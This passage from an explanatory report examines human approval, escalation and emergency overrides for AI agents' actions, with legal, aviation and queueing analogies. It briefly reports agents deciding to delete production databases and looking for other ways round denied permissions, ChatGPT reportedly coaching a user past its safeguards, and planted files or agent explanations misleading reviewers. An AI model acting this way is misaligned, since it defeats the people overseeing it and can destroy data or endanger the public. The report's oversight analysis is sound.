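The accompanying policy also allows a report to move up if level 0 fails. To count as protected whistleblowing, the report must make a serious allegation, come from an agent with privileged access to the information, and be consistent with the evidence. The planted folder would probably pass that consistency test, because reliable records might not contradict it until someone looked for them. It also comes with a false deadline, which could let the agent skip level 0. An institution that adopts the ladder should therefore decide for itself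 whether a case is urgent rather than rely on dates in the documents.

Escalation works best if no single refusal can end a case. The agent could send its concern to compliance without anyone's approval, since an internal report is easy to correct. The system would also send a sealed copy to the ombudsman, who would open it if compliance closed the case without giving reasons or if the files named someone senior. The ombudsman would ask insiders for facts but could go to a regulator without their consent. A second person should still confirm that the evidence is genuine before anything leaves the company. This process takes more work than using a single approver, and the ombudsman would need a limit on how many reports the agent can send.

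Existing law offers only partial support. The EU's whistleblower directive requires internal and external reporting channels, proper investigation and protection against retaliation. Slavkovik and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the directive protects a person who sets up an automated system to make reports, or who would be liable for a wrongful report.

### Psychiatric detention and biometric identification

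English law requires several people to agree before a hospital can detain someone for a psychiatric assessment, and it regulates how they reach their views. Under section 2 of the Mental Health Act 1983, two doctors must each examine the patient. If they do so separately, no more than five days may pass between the examinations. One doctor must be officially approved as a specialist in mental disorder. If that doctor doesn't already know the patient, the other one should, where practicable.

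The doctors only make recommendations. The application usually comes from an approved mental health professional, often a social worker, who must interview the patient and be satisfied that detention in hospital is the most appropriate way to provide care. Detention can last up to 28 days, and the patient can appeal to a tribunal in the first 14.

The three assessors therefore each see the patient instead of relying on the same file. One may know the patient's history, and the professional answers a broader question than the doctors do. The rules on conflicts of interest also bar an assessor who employs or directs one of the others, and don't allow all three to come from the same clinical team unless the need is urgent. A company could divide the work similarly when an agent proposes to suspend an employee for misconduct. One approver would check whether the evidence is genuine, and another,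 from a different department, would hear the employee and consider milder measures. A hearing is less suitable before a fraud report, since it could prompt the suspect to destroy evidence.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a two-person rule for high-risk remote biometric identification systems, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. An organization may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception is broad because it covers fields where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

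The Act requires less independence than the English detention rules. According to its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, the two people may come from the same organization and one may be the system's operator. The second person would add more by checking whether the identified person was in another city that day than by looking again at the same blurred image. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

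### OpenAI's referrals to the police

OpenAI already has people decide whether to report ChatGPT users to the police. Automated systems flag conversations for human reviewers, who can alert the authorities to a credible and imminent threat, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. The company says it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause.

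In June 2025, this system flagged a user in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. Some urged OpenAI to call, but its leaders decided that the conversations did not meet the threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, the user is believed to have killed two people at home and six at a school in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

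A dozen reviewers is far more than a two-person rule would require, but they were all judging the same conversations against the same threshold. Israel National News reports that the local police had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. Neither the company nor the police had both sets of information. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, but it would have let the police compare the conversations with what they knew from their earlier visits.

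A service with a lower threshold would report many more harmless people to the police. Suppose it has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning violence. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users would produce about 10,000 false alarms, or 111 for each real threat it catches. Human reviewers can remove many of these, but a violent story may read like a real plan. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown predicts more wrongful flags as OpenAI strengthens its reporting. He recalls that automated reports of child abuse images have implicated parents who photographed their own children in the bath.

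Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, and the company was also under pressure to review the cases it had already flagged. Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over its failure to notify the authorities. The province filed the suit in California, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes its allegation that OpenAI never delivered the promised reforms.

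An American journalist later found that ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot as advising, "Just be clever about it." If that account is right, the conversations that reached OpenAI's reviewers may not have included everything the shooter was asking, and adding more reviewers would not have revealed the rest.

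## Delay, workload and emergencies

Every request held for approval takes a reviewer's time and makes someone wait. The wait can grow much faster than the number of requests, and in an emergency it can do more harm than the mistake the reviewer is meant to catch.

### How requests pile up

Suppose the database engineer needs five minutes on average to review a request, and can therefore handle μ = 12 an hour. If λ requests arrive per hour, the average time from request to answer, including the review, is

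W = 1 / (μ − λ) hours.

At 2 requests an hour, the delay is 6 minutes, most of which is the review itself. At 10 an hour it is 30 minutes, and at 11 it is 60. At 12 or more, the backlog grows without limit.

An engineer who receives 10 requests an hour has nothing to review for a sixth of the time. Requests still wait because they arrive unevenly. If three arrive within a minute, two of them have to wait, even if the engineer is idle an hour later.

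The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that review times vary randomly (many short, a few long), and that one reviewer with no other work takes the requests in order. If every review took exactly five minutes, the average time from request to decision at 10 requests an hour would be 17.5 minutes instead of 30. Most approvers will take longer than the formula predicts, because they have meetings and other work, and because an agent working through a list can send 20 requests at once. Even under the formula's assumptions, about one request in seven takes more than an hour when 10 arrive per hour.

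Each extra request also delays the others. When an eleventh request an hour raises each request's wait from half an hour to an hour, the total wait rises from 5 hours to 11. One trivial request an hour therefore adds 6 hours of waiting, 5 of which fall on other people's requests.

A second reviewer can shorten or lengthen the wait, depending on the rule. The table uses the same assumptions, with 10 requests an hour and no refusals.

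| Arrangement | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30 minutes |
| Two reviewers, whoever is free approves | 6 minutes |
| Two reviewers must both approve, each at their own pace | 42 minutes |
| Two reviewers must both approve, one after the other | 60 minutes |

Reviewers can also shorten the queue by reading each request less thoroughly. If the lone engineer spends two minutes on each request instead of five, the average wait at 10 requests an hour falls from 30 minutes to 3. People notice the shorter wait, but they don't notice that review has become less thorough until a harmful request gets through. A busy queue therefore encourages careless approval even before reviewers get tired.

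Sending reviewers fewer requests is safer. According to Vorwerck, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. A filter like that would cut 11 requests an hour to about one, and the average wait from an hour to less than six minutes. But any harmful action that the model misclassifies as routine would go ahead without a human check.

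### When approvers are away

If each approver is reachable 90% of the time, a rule that needs both of two approvers can be met 0.9² = 81% of the time. A rule that accepts any two of three can be met

3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%

of the time. Over a 168-hour week, the first rule leaves the company without a quorum for about 32 hours and the second for less than 5.

This calculation assumes that the approvers' absences are unrelated, but colleagues in one office sleep at the same hours and go to the same meetings. If all three are away during the same 10% of the week, both rules can be met only 90% of the time, and the third approver does not improve availability. An approver in another time zone would help more, particularly with requests that arrive at night.

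AWS warns that approval workflows without a time limit can leave agents stalled indefinitely. It recommends monitoring queue length and either passing unanswered requests to a secondary reviewer or falling back to a safe default. Refusal is the safe default for a deletion, but neither approving nor refusing by default is safe when the request is to revoke a stolen login.

AWS also wants each request to include the agent's reasoning so that the reviewer can decide quickly. Such explanations could mislead the reviewer, as they did a trusting approver in the tests by Kodathala and colleagues.

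### What happened to review when code output doubled

The best measurements of reviewers' workload come from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The study's main estimate is that AI caused an increase of about 1.5 times, but this is somewhat uncertain because developers chose when to start using it.

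The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total had also grown, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review as before. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

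The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful reading and to have approved most of the extra pull requests without it.

Careful review also became slower. Among merged pull requests that received a commented review, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from the first commit. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The delay across all the company's merged pull requests peaked and then fell, but He and colleagues found that it fell because more changes bypassed careful human review.

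The effect on quality is less clear. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature after merging AI-written code. Perhaps many of the lost reviews would have caught little, or the automated reviewers caught the same faults. The study found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but its measures miss outages and slow damage. The company had many new projects and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so other firms may see smaller gains in output and less pressure on review.

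Merging more code on automated review alone is defensible when a team can reverse a bad merge. But if a company cleared a backlog of deletion requests this way, its two-person rule would lapse when its agents were busiest.

A similar pattern appears in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 open-source repositories from AI developers and other organizations with AI projects. A human other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, though this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. The rate fell below 30% for accounts that operate fleets of agents. It was already only about 50% for those accounts in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference comes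 from who runs the agents.

Automated reviewers also create some work. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they were reviewing were valid. The study found no support for the idea that AI review eliminates the problem of volume, although its data show only correlations.

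There is less evidence on how much permission prompts slow work. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, but does not explain how it made the comparison. Users who chose auto mode may already have been more productive. If the prompts caused the whole difference, they reduced the other users' output by a fifth. Those prompts interrupt people throughout the day, so a rule that holds two deletions a month should reduce output far less.

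### Amazon's case against human approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that human approval "isn't necessarily the gold standard" for controlling agents. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* relays his argument. He compares approvers to emergency nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day and to fewer after weeks of false ones. Safety researchers call this normalization of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the usual practice. Brandwine says someone who repeatedly approves agents' actions will do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job."

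He also describes agents that get stuck on a destructive plan. An agent asked to upgrade a database may decide to delete and recreate it, much as Kiro did with its environment. If the software says only that the agent lacks permission, the agent looks for another way to delete the database. Brandwine says that Amazon gets "dramatically better results" by explaining that the deletion would affect production. He gives no figures, but the advice is easy to follow, and an approver who refuses a request can also give a reason. The approval requirement must still cover other ways of deleting the database, in case the agent ignores the explanation.

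Amazon's alternative is to make the person who deploys an agent responsible for whatever it does. Each agent has its own identity, so its actions appear separately from its owner's in the logs. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and further limits depend on the task.

In December 2026 AWS announced Greenlight, a service that translates a company's rules into mathematical form, checks possible sequences of an agent's actions against them, and blocks violations. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that Matt Garman, the head of AWS, argued that an error rate of 0.1% repeated over 1,000 steps leaves about a 35% chance of success. (The figure is closer to 37% if errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task.) A person who spent five minutes checking each step would need about 83 hours, so Amazon is right that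 people can't check them all.

Alarm fatigue is an argument only against frequent approvals. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* reports that Amazon objects to human oversight at a high pace but does not want to abolish it. Nurses can stop responding to alarms that sound all day, but an engineer who receives two deletion requests a month does not face that overload. AWS's own approval tiers still send irreversible deletions to a person.

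Formal rules also have gaps that a person might fill. Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* quotes Bice, of AWS, who concedes that a proof covers only the rules and the system the company has modelled. If the company had wrongly modelled a production database as a test copy, a rule against deleting production databases would not protect it, but an engineer who looked inside might recognize the mistake.

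Amazon also has a commercial interest in the subject. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says that customers who get their infrastructure, agents and security controls from one provider need independent ways to test whether the controls work.

Another AWS executive, Deoras, proposes sandboxes to avoid overwhelming customers with oversight. In Fortune (2026), he describes agents that test their ideas and make their mistakes in a controlled environment before touching production. Sandboxes suit a database upgrade, which a team can rehearse on a copy. They are less useful for an email to a regulator, because the main risk is how real people respond.

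IBM also warns that keeping a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". A company could have a tired employee click through hundreds of requests, then blame that employee for approving the one that caused damage. Limiting how many requests each approver receives reduces this problem. Amazon emphasizes ownership, but knowing who was responsible for a deletion doesn't restore the data.

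### Emergency overrides

Suppose an intruder has stolen an administrator's login and is wiping the company's computers. A security agent notices and asks to revoke the login. At the reported speed of the Stryker attack, about 440 devices a minute, the intruder would wipe about 13,000 devices during a 30-minute wait for approval and more than 2,600 during a 6-minute wait. Amazon's security chief, Stephen Schmidt, told Observer that Amazon already uses AI to detect and respond to threats far more quickly than people could on their own.

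Revoking an administrator's access normally requires a second approval, and the approver may be asleep. An emergency override lets someone act without that approval when waiting for it would be worse than skipping it. Engineers often call this "break-glass" access, after fire alarms that people reach by breaking a pane.

In a sound override, the on-call engineer might log in with a separate emergency credential, choose the action and enter a reason. The gate would carry out the action immediately, alert every regular approver, and write the details to a log that the engineer cannot edit. The emergency access would expire after an hour.

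The company should give the credential to a few named people and keep it separate from their everyday accounts, which an intruder may already control. An agent should be able to call the engineer but not declare the emergency itself. Otherwise, a misread log or an instruction planted in a file could lead the agent to switch off the two-person rule.

The override should also cover only reversible actions that contain damage, such as suspending accounts, disconnecting machines and freezing payments. Deleting data or erasing logs would still need two approvals. That way, if an intruder tricks the engineer into using the override, the company suffers an outage but keeps its data and evidence.

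Someone who did not take part should review each use of the override, ideally by the next working day. The reviewer needs to establish what the threat was, whether an approver could have answered in time, and whether the action went further than necessary. The company should then reverse any changes that are no longer needed. It shouldn't punish an engineer for an honest mistake, or the next engineer may hesitate while an attack spreads. But if staff use the override every week, it has clearly become one of the shortcuts Brandwine describes, and the company has too few approvers or holds too many actions for approval.

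The Air Force's two-person rule for nuclear weapons has a narrow emergency exception. Wellerstein (2018), in *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, quotes the 2013 version, which permits departing from the rule when an emergency immediately threatens the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon, weapon system or critical component. A fire in a maintenance bay could qualify. Under the instruction, "war plan exercises are not considered emergencies", so units can't suspend the rule to speed up a drill. A company could define an emergency by the damage under way and state that deadlines and product launches don't count.

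### The cockpit rule after Germanwings

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, then locked the door and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps. All 150 people on board died. Airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out. Crew outside could open the door by entering an emergency code on a keypad if the pilots fell unconscious, but anyone inside could block the keypad with a switch.

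The keypad was an emergency override, and the switch disabled it. The switch could stop a hijacker who had forced a crew member to reveal the code, but it also let a pilot who meant harm keep everyone else out. A company has to make a similar choice about who can disable its override. If any administrator can, an intruder with a stolen administrator account can too.

Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency recommended that airlines keep at least two crew members in the cockpit at all times, including at least one qualified pilot. In practice, a flight attendant came in whenever a pilot left. The attendant couldn't fly the aircraft and might not recognize a wrong setting, so would not have counted as a second party under the Air Force's standard. But an attendant could open the door for the other pilot, which might have prevented the crash of Flight 9525.

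In 2016 the agency relaxed its recommendation and let airlines decide after assessing their own risks. Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. They argued that it had not made flying safer and that the changeover kept the cockpit door open longer, which gave a hijacker more opportunity. Crashes of this kind are so rare that a few years without one could not show whether the rule worked. Reasonable people could disagree about how airlines should weigh a small risk on every flight against a much rarer catastrophe.

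### When a second approval is worth its cost

A company can make the comparison explicit. It should require the second approval when

p × L × s > R + D + F.

Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, L is the loss if it is, and s is the share of that harm that the extra check would prevent and the other checks would miss. R is the cost of the reviewer's time, D is the loss from delay, and F is the expected loss from false denials.

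The numbers in this table are invented. In both columns, a review takes five minutes, and the reviewer costs 120 dollars an hour and has a 5% chance of refusing a sound request.

| | Delete a production database | Refund 300 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm (p) | 1% | 1% |
| Loss if harmful (L) | $500,000 | $300 |
| Share the extra check prevents (s) | 50% | 50% |
| **Expected benefit** | **$2,500** | **$1.50** |
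| Reviewer's time (R) | $10 | $10 |
| Delay (D) | $20 | $2 |
| False denials (F) | $10 | $1 |
| **Expected cost** | **$40** | **$13** |

The deletion should need a second approval, and the refund shouldn't. Rearranging the formula shows that if the costs stay at 13 dollars, approval becomes worthwhile for refunds above 13 / (0.01 × 0.5) = 2,600 dollars. The delay figure for refunds may be too low, because it should include the time each refund review adds to everybody else's wait.

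Doubling p, L or s has the same effect on the benefit, but the loss L usually matters most because it varies far more between actions. In this example the two losses differ by a factor of more than 1,600, while the costs differ by a factor of about three. Even a poor approver can be worthwhile when the loss is large. If s is only 5.2%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught what the classifier had missed, the expected benefit for the database is still 260 dollars.

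Approval is worth less if a company can limit the possible loss. If a protected backup lets it restore the database within an hour and limits the loss to 5,000 dollars, the expected benefit of approval falls to 25 dollars, less than its cost. Narrower permissions also reduce the possible loss. Garman wrote in November that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*.

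The chance of harm, p, is harder to estimate. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* proposes that agents earn wider permissions through sustained reliability and lose them when their performance drops. This makes sense for refunds, where a company soon has thousands of results. But if an agent has proposed only 24 deletions in a year and all were sound, the true rate of harmful proposals could still plausibly be as high as 12%. A good record on refunds is weak evidence about deletions, so the company should not lower p for deletions because of it.

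In an emergency, the cost of delay can exceed the benefit of approval. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the security agent's alarms about administrators are false, that wrongly suspending an administrator costs 2,000 dollars, and that an approver would catch 80% of these mistakes. The expected benefit of approval is 0.5 × 2,000 × 0.8 = 800 dollars per alarm. If a real intruder does 1,000 dollars of damage a minute, a 30-minute wait costs 0.5 × 30 × 1,000 = 15,000 dollars on average, so the agent should suspend the login first and let a person review it afterwards. If an approver always answered within a minute, the wait would cost only about 500 dollars. Prior approval could then be worthwhile, provided the approver almost never refused a justified suspension.
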